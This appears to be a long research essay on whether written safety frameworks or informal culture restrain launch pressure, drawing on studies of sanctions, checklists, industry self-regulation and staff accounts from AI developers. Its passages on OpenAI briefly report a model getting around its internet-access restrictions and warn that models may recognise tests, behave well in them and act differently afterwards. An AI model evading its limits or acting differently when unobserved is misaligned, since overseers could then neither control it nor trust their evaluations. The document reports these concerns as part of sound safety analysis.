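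Bazerman and Tenbrunsel (2011), in *Ethical Breakdowns*, later advised managers to avoid "forcing" ethics through surveillance and sanctions. This advice goes further than these experiments, which found only that weak penalties can backfire. Their main example is the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. Ford's engineers had found the danger in crash tests, but the company faced intense competition and the assembly line was ready. Executives compared the cost of a redesign with the likely cost of lawsuits and went ahead. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel suspect that few of them thought they were making an unethical choice. That is plausible, but it is an inference about what the executives were thinking, made decades later, and nothing in the case shows that a weak sanction led them to compare the costs.

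Other research on penalties is mixed. *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations*, a review chapter, argues that penalties can undermine people's own motives to cooperate and their trust in one another. But Nolan (2016) used an experimental game to study how market incentives and regulation affect people's willingness to sanction each other informally, and concluded, as the title says, that *Environmental Policies Can Buttress Conservation Norms*. Chui and Grieder note in *The Effects of Investigative Sanctioning Systems on Wrongdoing, Reporting, and Helping* that companies have spent two decades building systems to detect and punish wrongdoing, while evidence on their overall effect has remained limited.

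### Changing what supervisors talk about

Dov Zohar, a management researcher at the Technion in Israel, tried to change what workers heard from their bosses every day without changing the safety rules. In his experiment, reported in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (2002), supervisors received weekly feedback, based on interviews with their workers, about how often their conversations concerned safety. The supervisors' managers saw the same figures and used them to stress that safety had priority.

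*The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) reports that the share of conversations that concerned safety rose from 9% to an average of 58%. Minor injuries fell significantly in the 18 groups whose supervisors received feedback and did not change in 18 comparison groups. Zohar also found lasting improvements in earplug use and in safety climate, meaning employees' shared view of how much safety really counts when it competes with output.

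Zohar and Luria then tried the method at an oil refinery and two food plants, with three months of feedback followed by four months of observation.

| Site | Conversations about safety, before | By the end of the follow-up | Unsafe behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery, refining section | 35% | 70% | Near zero |
| Refinery, canning and distribution | 25% | 65% | Near zero |
| Pasta and baked goods plant | 54% | 68% | Near zero |
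| Dairy plant | 15% | Nearly 50% | About 30% |

Zohar and Luria describe no comparison groups at these plants, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. For example, a multinational known for emphasizing safety had recently taken control of the pasta plant.

The dairy plant is the most relevant to a delayed launch. Workers there were supposed to keep doors shut, partly to contain noise, so forklift drivers had to stop, open the door, drive through, stop again and close it, many times a day. Many workers jammed the doors open instead, and this habit improved less than any other behaviour the researchers tracked. Zohar and Luria think this was because following the rule took extra time and effort. If so, a supervisor's attention may be least effective for the rules that slow work down most.

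Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, ran a stronger test at a heavy manufacturing company with 26 work teams. They randomly assigned half the supervisors to receive two feedback sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart. However, they had to swap two teams when a supervisor close to retirement refused to take part. The sessions covered how much seven to nine of the team's workers thought the supervisor cared about safety, speed and teamwork. The supervisors set their own goals for the next round.

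On a three-point scale, the workers' ratings of how much safety mattered to these supervisors rose from 1.84 to 2.78, and the ratings for speed fell from 2.27 to 1.41. In the comparison teams, the safety ratings rose only from 1.68 to 1.89 and the speed ratings hardly changed. Two outside auditors, who did not know which teams were in which group, inspected the workplaces. Their average score for protection against hazards rose from 6.0 to 7.8 out of 10 in the feedback teams and went from 6.2 to 6.1 in the others. The audits deserve more weight than the workers' ratings, because the paper contains some mistake in how it describes or reports those ratings. Its averages for teamwork include figures below 1 on a scale that supposedly starts at 1.

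The company already had a formal safety policy, and managers introduced the project to close the gap between that policy and shop-floor practice. Conditions improved when supervisors' everyday priorities changed, which is good evidence that informal norms affect how far people follow written rules. But the norms changed with help from a senior manager, who backed the project, and from researchers, who measured what supervisors communicated. That measurement is itself a kind of formal control.

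It is unclear how long the effect lasts. Zohar and Polachek took their final measurements six to eight weeks after the feedback ended, and cancelled a one-year follow-up because the company changed owners. They did not count injuries. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, listed only a handful of comparable studies. Their field experiment, in health care, also improved safety climate and behaviour. They found that the way an organisation carried out the programme affected how well it worked.

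The method may also depend on supervisors being able to see the work. *The effect of workers' visibility on effectiveness of intervention programs* examines this through plant layout, on the theory that supervisors have less incentive to talk about safety with workers they rarely see. This dependence could limit the method's use at AI developers, where careful testing is hard to observe.

### From one choice to a launch

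Participants in these experiments chose among fixed options. McNamara's developers could not propose a third option, and participants in Tenbrunsel and Messick's studies could not renegotiate the penalty. A company preparing a launch can move the date, narrow the release or rewrite the rule. The experiments provide no evidence about rewriting the rule, which was often the lowest-cost choice in the cost model.

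A launch decision also takes weeks and involves many people. That could weaken the effect of hurry, since someone who misses a problem at first may notice it days later. It could also make matters worse if each small concession becomes the starting point for the next, as happened at NASA. We can't learn which is more likely from an experiment that observes only one choice per person.

Researchers could run a closer test by giving experienced evaluators the same ambiguous Safeguards Report and randomly varying whether the launch is three or thirty days away and whether a written rule requires reasons for approval. They would need about 170 evaluators on each side of the comparison to reliably detect a 15-percentage-point difference in approval rates. Testing whether the rule weakens the deadline's effect by the same 15 points would take four times as many, probably far more than any one developer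 employs. The experiment would still measure only the evaluators' recommendations, not the final decision.

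## Field studies of written rules in other industries

Companies and hospitals have adopted written safety and ethics rules for decades, and researchers have followed some of these organisations for years afterwards. Their studies cover whole organisations and real harm, which experiments on individual choices cannot. The main difficulty is selection, because organisations that adopt a rule usually differ from those that don't, and a gap between them may have existed before the rule.

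### Having a code and enforcing it

In a 2010 meta-analysis, *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño pooled more than 30 years of research on unethical choices at work. They distinguished between having a code of conduct, enforcing it, and the organisation's ethical climate, meaning employees' shared sense of what counts as right there.

In an analysis that pooled several studies, simply having a code of conduct had no detectable effect on unethical choices, even though pooling gave the analysis far more statistical power than a single study has. People made fewer unethical choices where companies enforced their codes. They also made fewer in workplaces that stressed principles or other people's welfare, and more in workplaces where everyone looked after themselves.

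The finding on enforcement is tentative. *Good apples in good barrels* cautions that it comes from a limited number of studies, and adds that conscientious people respond more to enforcement than others do. Many studies also rely on employees' own answers, and someone who thinks well of an employer may report both strict enforcement and good behaviour. Meta-analyses also disagree about whether codes have any effect by themselves. One, a doctoral dissertation on corporate crime, found a positive effect for codes as well as for enforcement and support from top managers.

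Weaver, Treviño and Cochran's *Corporate Ethics Practices in the Mid-1990s* surveyed the largest American companies. Of the 254 that replied, 98% had some kind of ethics code, according to *How serious is big business about ethics*, a Newswise press release on the survey. Most had chosen ethics activities that Weaver and colleagues called lower-cost and possibly more symbolic.

The same researchers looked for the reasons in *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance* (1999). They contrasted decoupled ethics programmes with integrated ones, which affect ordinary decisions such as who gets promoted. Survey and archival data generally supported their prediction that outside pressure encourages programmes that are easy to decouple, while committed top managers may encourage either kind. In a companion study, *Corporate ethics programs as control systems* (1999), outside factors had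 more influence on a programme's scope, and managers' commitment had more on how it tried to control people.

These findings are correlations and may not apply to AI developers. But they suggest that governments and customers can get a company to write a longer safety framework without greatly changing how its executives treat a launch date.

### Responsible Care

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans did not distinguish much between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

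Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but required no specific results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association, whose approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

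King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what its size and type of production would predict, because a large pesticide factory will emit more than a small soap factory however well its managers run it.

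The firms that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and they polluted more than others in their own line of business. A simple comparison of emissions would therefore have made the programme look bad even if it worked, so King and Lenox compared yearly improvement instead. They also ran a fixed-effects analysis, which removes constant differences between firms by comparing each firm with itself over time.

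The table gives their estimates of how much faster members improved than non-members, with approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors. Negative numbers mean members improved more slowly. For scale, the standard deviation of a firm's yearly improvement was about 0.4.

| Level | Members against non-members | Each firm or facility against itself |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | −0.045 (−0.072 to −0.018) | −0.070 (−0.148 to +0.008) |
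| Facilities | −0.021 (−0.037 to −0.005) | −0.009 (−0.050 to +0.032) |

The left-hand column suggests that members did worse, but the difference could come from something the researchers did not measure. The right-hand column reduces much of that problem but relies only on firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox sensibly did not conclude that Responsible Care slowed its members down. They were more confident that it had not sped them up, and the intervals are consistent with only a small benefit at most.

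After 1990, non-members of Responsible Care sped up their yearly reductions by about 11 percentage points, and members by about two. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50%, so anyone looking only at the total could easily have credited the programme. Non-members may have sped up more because Responsible Care drew public attention to the companies outside it. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more carefully from the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

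King and Lenox contrasted the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that had twice given the federal regulator its assessment of a member. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown. They suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from informed outsiders, though nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition, either of which might explain its better record.

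By 2002, the chemical industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme verified by third parties, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credits this research with directly helping the programme improve.

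### Promises under inspection

A later study of air pollution shows the regulator's role more clearly. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed industrial facilities subject to the US Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. They examined which of the facilities that had formally committed to police themselves then improved their compliance.

Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions, and if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep it.

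Close inspection makes it harder for a company to pretend it is keeping a promise, whereas an explicit threat can lead it to promise whatever will make the threat go away. The result about threats could also be due to selection, since regulators tend to threaten facilities they already distrust, and facilities that volunteer may have been more willing to comply in the first place. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

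### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, few enough to read aloud in an operating theatre. The team goes through them in three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the room. Among other things, they confirm the patient's identity, check whether the patient has had antibiotics, and introduce themselves by name and role.

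Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced a checklist at eight hospitals, in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, then studied checklist adoption across the province. They used health records from 101 hospitals to compare the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards, adjusting for differences in patients' risk.

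| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Complications before | 11% | 3.86% |
| Complications after | 7% | 3.82% |

Deaths fell by almost half in the eight hospitals, but that estimate is based on only about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after. In Ontario, deaths fell by about 8%, which could easily be chance. The Ontario result is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so checklists may still reduce deaths, but a halving is very unlikely in hospitals like Ontario's.

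The hospitals' initial death rates may explain some of the difference. Deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the four hospitals in poorer countries, and from 0.9% to 0.6% in the four in richer countries. The latter change was not statistically significant. But even a fall of one third is inconsistent with the Ontario data, so there is probably another cause as well.

Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, doubted that Ontario's surgical teams were using the checklist. Their hospitals had reported almost perfect compliance, which he considered unlikely (*Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, The Hospitalist). If he was right, Urbach and colleagues measured the effect of requiring hospitals to report using the checklist rather than the effect of using it.

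However, teams in the eight hospitals often skipped items too, and their patients still did better. Patient Safety Solutions' newsletter, *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, describes a debate over whether the checklist itself or an accompanying change in culture caused the improvement. Staff may have talked to each other more, or taken more care because the local researchers who introduced the checklist were recording how teams used it. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so they could not rule out the effect of other changes during the same months.

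Three months may also be too short for a new habit to form. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a study by Ramsay and colleagues that followed every acute hospital in Scotland from 2000 to 2014. The death rate among surgical patients had been falling by 0.003 percentage points a year. It fell by 0.069 points a year while hospitals were adopting the checklist and by 0.019 points a year afterwards. There was no similar change among other patients, which makes a general improvement in Scottish hospitals a less likely explanation. But hospitals adopted the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so the study cannot separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme.

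Results elsewhere vary widely. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies, including an American one in which infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but deaths went from 0.9% to 1.0%. Researchers who examine many outcomes will usually find one that improved.

Ordering hospitals to use a checklist probably has a small effect at best in its first months. A checklist combined with training and local support may do considerably more, though the evidence for that is weaker than it appears from the eight hospitals' figures.

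### Safety climate and injuries

If culture accounted for much of the effect in those hospitals, organisations with a better safety climate should have fewer accidents. Zohar's interventions suggested that managers can improve the climate but provided little evidence about injuries. Several meta-analyses have examined the link between safety climate and accidents in workplaces.

*Workplace Safety* (2009), by Michael Christian and colleagues, compared many possible causes of accidents and injuries, including workers' personalities and knowledge. The safety climate shared by a work group was the factor most strongly associated with accidents and injuries. Sharon Clarke's 2006 review, *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Performance*, found only a weak link between climate and accidents, which generalised across settings only in studies that measured climate first and accidents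 later.

Timing matters because accidents also change people's opinions. In *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. Workers who have just seen a colleague hurt tend to conclude that management doesn't care much about safety. Of the parts of safety climate, workers' view of management's commitment was the most robust predictor of injuries. This supports the idea that informal priorities affect harm, but much of the raw correlation probably comes from the effect of injuries on climate.

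### Whether rules and norms replace or strengthen each other

Formal and informal control are substitutes if a company weakens its informal control by adding formal control, and complements if each makes the other work better.

The best-known field evidence for substitution comes from ten Israeli day-care centres. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) that six of the centres began charging parents a small fine for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late collections at those centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine was dropped. There was no such change at the four centres without a fine. Apparently, parents had felt an unwritten duty not to keep the teachers waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. A norm displaced by a rule may not return when the rule is removed.

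Studies of businesses more often find that formal contracts and informal norms complement each other. Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger examined contracts for outsourced information services in *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (2002). Managers who wrote more customised contracts also tended to rely more on trust and cooperation, and using both was associated with better results. However, companies chose their own contracts, so well-run companies may simply be good at both.

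*Compliance and values oriented ethics programs* makes a similar comparison inside one large financial company. Employees who thought the company's ethics programme was about affirming values scored better on seven measures of attitudes and behaviour, while those who thought it was about compliance scored better on fewer of them. Both perceptions had some value, which suggests that compliance and values work more as complements than as substitutes, though the evidence is again a survey of opinions.

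The balance between formal and informal controls can change as a company grows. Cardinal, Sitkin and Long followed a moving company through its first ten years for *Balancing and Rebalancing in the Creation and Evolution of Organizational Control* (2004). Its managers repeatedly changed the mix, and an imbalance between the two was an important reason. One company cannot establish a general pattern, but a study over ten years can capture shifts that a survey would miss. Kreutzer and colleagues, in *Formal and Informal Control as Complement or Substitute?* (2016), argue that whether the two kinds of control complement or substitute for each other depends on the task environment, meaning the conditions in which people do the work.

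A plausible way to reconcile these findings is that a rule weakens a norm when it specifies how much of the norm people can ignore, and strengthens the norm when it helps people act on it. A requirement that a named evaluator sign the safety report gives a worried evaluator a reason to insist on another week of testing. A rule allowing up to 5% of attacks to succeed could lead the same evaluator to stop investigating once the success rate falls to 4.9%.

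### Rare harm and slow feedback at AI developers

These studies were possible because the researchers could count outcomes. Surgeons usually know within 30 days whether a patient has survived, and chemical plants must report their emissions every year. King and Lenox did not use accidents to measure a company's performance because accidents are too rare to reveal much about it.

It is especially hard to measure whether written rules at AI developers prevent rare, serious harm. Suppose that one model release in 100 led to serious harm and that a written rule halved the risk. Researchers would need about 4,700 releases with the rule and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even with data from 200,000 operations in Ontario, researchers could not tell whether checklists cut deaths by a fifth or had no effect. Researchers will not be able to learn from catastrophe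 statistics whether safety frameworks work, so they will have to use intermediate measures, such as how often attackers get past a safeguard or how long testers spend on repeat runs.

Responsible Care's rules are the closest in these studies to an AI safety framework. Competing companies wrote both kinds of commitments largely for themselves and assessed their own progress. The comparison applies best to the parts of a framework that require a process without setting a standard for the result. It is weaker for rules that can block a release, because Responsible Care never required a company to stop selling anything. Selection bias is also harder to account for in AI, because King and Lenox could compare members with more than 1,000 non-members, whereas there are few leading AI developers and most have frameworks.

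Lenox also notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) that a firm's failure to self-regulate often harms the whole industry, not just that firm. An AI developer could likewise keep all the revenue from an early launch while its rivals share the public anger if something goes wrong.

Whether a code is enforced, and not just written down, probably matters as much for staff at AI developers as for staff elsewhere. But a code of conduct mostly lets managers discipline employees, while a safety framework is supposed to restrain the managers too. Studies of companies punishing employees are therefore weak evidence about whether a company will enforce a rule against its own chief executive. Short and Toffel's results are more relevant because the regulators were outside the company, but those regulators also knew what a violation looked like, which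 is often unclear with an AI model.

The evidence from surgical checklists applies least well to AI developers' hardest judgements. Surgeons have good reason to believe that giving antibiotics on time prevents infections, so a team that follows the checklist is doing something useful. AI evaluators have much less evidence about which tests predict harm. The comparison with surgery works well for simpler steps, such as confirming that monitoring is on before a launch.

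Safety climate is easier to study because researchers can survey a laboratory's staff without waiting for a disaster. They should still treat high scores with caution. If injuries shape the climate more than the climate prevents injuries, staff may rate a laboratory's commitment to safety highly mainly because it has gone two years without an incident.

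## What AI staff say in interviews, surveys and resignations

Interviews can show what a tester expects to happen after asking for another week of testing, which counts of injuries or emissions cannot. Researchers began interviewing AI practitioners about commercial pressure before any developer had a frontier safety framework, and they mostly spoke to people who worked on the ethics of ordinary products. Much of the public evidence about frontier laboratories comes from staff who resigned and explained why.

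### Ethics teams and the launch date

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. In much of the work practitioners described, companies dealt with a harm only after it had come to light. Practitioners were short of time, and their employers rewarded other things. Rakova and colleagues recommended giving people the power to veto an AI system, which would allow an ethical objection to block its release.

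For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues looked more closely at why objections failed by interviewing 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. Hardly anyone these staff dealt with opposed ethics. Product teams were friendly and said they wanted to help, but they resisted recommendations that would delay a launch. Executives set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when a serious change would mean missing the date. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch.

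Performance targets made this worse. An intern at a company that made money from user engagement had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw anyone find evidence that strong. The burden of proof fell on people with doubts, as it did at NASA the evening before the *Challenger* launch.

The intern also had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganisations were especially damaging to ethics staff because they had little formal authority and relied on personal relationships to get anything done. Whether a product team fixed a problem could depend on who was on the team. One interviewee left his company because he expected to spot a problem just before a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection.

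Ali and colleagues interpret all this as decoupling, and the term fits fairly well. But the companies had mostly published principles, with few binding requirements behind them. The interviews are good evidence that teams can set aside a principle to meet a launch date, but a required approval is much harder to set aside. The researchers also told participants that they were interested in organisational barriers, so they probably heard more about failures than about times when a team fixed the problem.

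### Why a checklist needs support

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if companies wrote down fairness requirements. They held interviews and design workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who helped draft a fairness checklist covering each stage of a product's life.

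Participants said that without a formal process, the work fell to a few committed people, who lost standing with colleagues for slowing everyone down. One described having to be "this annoying squeaky wheel" because there was no checkpoint at which anyone was supposed to object. Another said that an overloaded team first drops the tasks outside the official process, even if it means well. Participants hoped that a checklist would let people raise a problem without becoming known as troublemakers.

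Something similar had already happened with accessibility for disabled people. One participant recalled that teams at first would not delay a release over accessibility problems, but "now they definitely block shipping". The written list had made the requirement clear, so it no longer mattered if only one person was asking. This is the best sign in these interviews that a written rule can come to outweigh a launch date, possibly by changing what colleagues think of the person who objects. But this is one person's recollection, and pressure from customers or the law may have helped.

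Participants also expected a checklist to fail if nothing else changed. Some worried that teams would fill it in superficially or game any numerical item, because their employers rewarded product managers for appearing to have done the right thing. Many thought executives would first have to make fairness a priority. Madaio and colleagues did not test whether their checklist changed any product, so the case that checklists need organisational support rests on these expectations and on experience in other fields, such as aviation, where pilots skipped items they considered redundant and missed critical actions.

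These three studies predate the current frameworks and mostly concern a different kind of harm. A more recent study suggests that the priorities of ordinary AI teams have not changed fundamentally. Of the 26 practitioners interviewed for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), only five put fairness ahead of new features or gave the two equal weight. Frontier developers may well take the risk of mass casualties more seriously than other companies take unfair software, but they also have more to lose from a delay.

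### Resignations from 2024 onwards

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), resigned in May 2024. He said that safety had lost out to products over the preceding years (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", so his criticism covered both informal norms and formal procedures.

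Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company was increasingly marginalising people whose main concern was the safety of very advanced AI. He said his worries about the company's culture began before November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. He also said Altman seemed to have been consolidating power, but acknowledged that he had not seen what went on behind the scenes.

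Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes him as saying he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week, for varying reasons. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the leading laboratories, including his former employer OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives".

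Statements like these are hard to use as evidence about particular decisions. Sharma gave no specific reason for leaving, and Coxon's main objection was to the race to build self-improving AI, which a company could join without breaking any of its own rules. Complaints about a single event are easier to check, such as those about OpenAI's week of testing GPT-4o, or employees' warnings before the 2026 testing breaches.

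Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an article in *The Atlantic* based on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. It describes Altman as apparently trying to get around safety processes to save time, and says the board had discovered a breach of the protocols of the Deployment Safety Board, an internal review body. This allegation concerns formal rules and comes from far more people than a single resignation letter. But reporters choose interviewees to establish a story, so the number of interviews does not show how common the interviewees' view was among staff.

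### David Robinson's case against OpenAI's culture

On 3 October 2026, *The Atlantic* published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" by David Robinson, who had worked at the company for three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He argued that the problem went deeper than specific rules or new laws.

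Robinson argues that people who succeed at a company like OpenAI do so through extreme confidence, so they assume they can solve problems as they arise. In his view, OpenAI turns this assumption into a method it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, sees what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards. He described the working rhythm as "perpetual sprints" and said the approach "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. His examples included the Hugging Face breach and a model getting around restrictions on its internet access.

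A company can tolerate periodic failures while each one is small and reversible. Robinson thinks this is ceasing to be true for AI, because an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than the meltdown of one nuclear reactor. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he also warned that testing before release cannot be relied on to catch the problem, because the latest models may recognise a test, behave well in it, and behave quite differently afterwards. If so, he concluded, developers can no longer proceed by trial and error.

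He called on AI companies to draw on the safety expertise of other fields and to run their laboratories like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy and slow planning that one human error cannot cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before anyone builds significantly more capable systems.

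Robinson considered the case for staying at OpenAI to change it from within, but he thought such change was nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", The Indian Express reported. According to Mint, the company also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. The reply has some substance, since OpenAI had cancelled the launch of a model that same week. But it does not really answer Robinson, because a company can stop when it sees a serious problem and still work too fast to see most of them.

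In a post that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called Robinson's central point, that the practices of professional safety engineering were not well enough established in AI, "substantial and correct". But he presented the problem as recent, saying that practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer sufficient for much more capable models. Robinson also described the need for safety engineering as new. If they are right, OpenAI's habits were tolerable until its models became much more capable, which is a less damning charge than the essay's title suggests.

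Two others argued about iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, regretted having helped to spread the idea. He still thought companies should learn from real use, but objected to them releasing products with known flaws, which speeds up releases but teaches little. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called the approach a massive success, and said that if scaling further had become too dangerous, iterative deployment was how the industry had found out. Brundage's distinction seems right and offers a practical test, because a company's records should show which flaws it knew about at launch.

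Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI's culture is broken but thinks that even the culture Robinson wants would be inadequate. He thinks redundancy and careful planning would handle the failures of today's systems, and would have been the right answer six months earlier, but would not be enough for an AI far more intelligent than the people supervising it. The two men may disagree less than this suggests, since Robinson's second demand is for science that does not exist yet. Robinson told *The Ezra Klein Show* that with alignment "we don't know how", and that more effort or resources alone would not solve the problem.

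Robinson's essay is strong evidence that someone who oversaw the safety reports thought the pace was reducing the care that went into them. It is weaker evidence that culture rather than the rules is to blame. The framework he helped write lets OpenAI's leadership accept whatever risk remains, so the company could rush and still comply fully. Under stricter rules that required outside approval, the same people might have launched more slowly. His remedy is also less purely cultural than his diagnosis, because nuclear plants and airports rely on licences, inspectors and very detailed written procedures as well as shared habits of care.

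### Speaking up

If culture matters as much as Robinson thinks, much depends on whether employees can say that something is wrong. OpenAI employees report violations under a Raising Concerns Policy that is separate from the company's safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25% for speak-up culture because the framework guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. The score reflects the framework's wording, and the separate policy may offer protections that the framework does not repeat. Staff give less weight to a written promise than to what they see happen to colleagues.

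On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. They were Tomek Korbak, from the safety team, and Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on alignment. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had let staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate from its offices for six days. Korbak has said he was the technical contact for that investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

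Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* describes an open letter in which the researchers gave their side to OpenAI's board and safety committees. Korbak wrote separately that the company had cited the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, without giving him further details. The letter said that Balesni, who worked with other companies to keep AI models monitorable, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. All three feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

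OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’*, which carries a BBC report, says the BBC understands that safety concerns were not the reason for the firings, but does not explain how the BBC knows this.

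The public evidence does not establish retaliation. All three had openly criticised the pace of AI development for weeks beforehand. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. If the company had simply wanted to punish public criticism, it could have done so earlier. It had also made a similar dismissal before. In April 2024, it fired two researchers, one of them from a safety team, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

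Whatever their motive, the dismissals could still discourage people from speaking. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three shared or which rule they broke, so employees who deal with outside evaluators cannot tell what they are allowed to share, and the safest response is to share less. The company may therefore keep its lively internal debates but lose some of the candour with outsiders that independent checks depend on. An outside reviewer with access to the investigation could learn a lot by asking whether other employees had shared similar material and kept their jobs.

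### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who resign in protest are not typical of their colleagues. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff and 200 of them think it is careless. If 30% of those critics leave and publicly criticise the company, while 1% of the others leave and publicly praise it, 60 of the 68 statements (88%) will be critical. If 600 staff think the company is careless and the same percentages apply, the critical share rises only to 98%. Outsiders can therefore learn very little about opinion inside the company from the tone of public departures. They can learn more from the number of departures, which rises from 68 to 184 in this example, but only if they know how many people work there and how readily critics leave.

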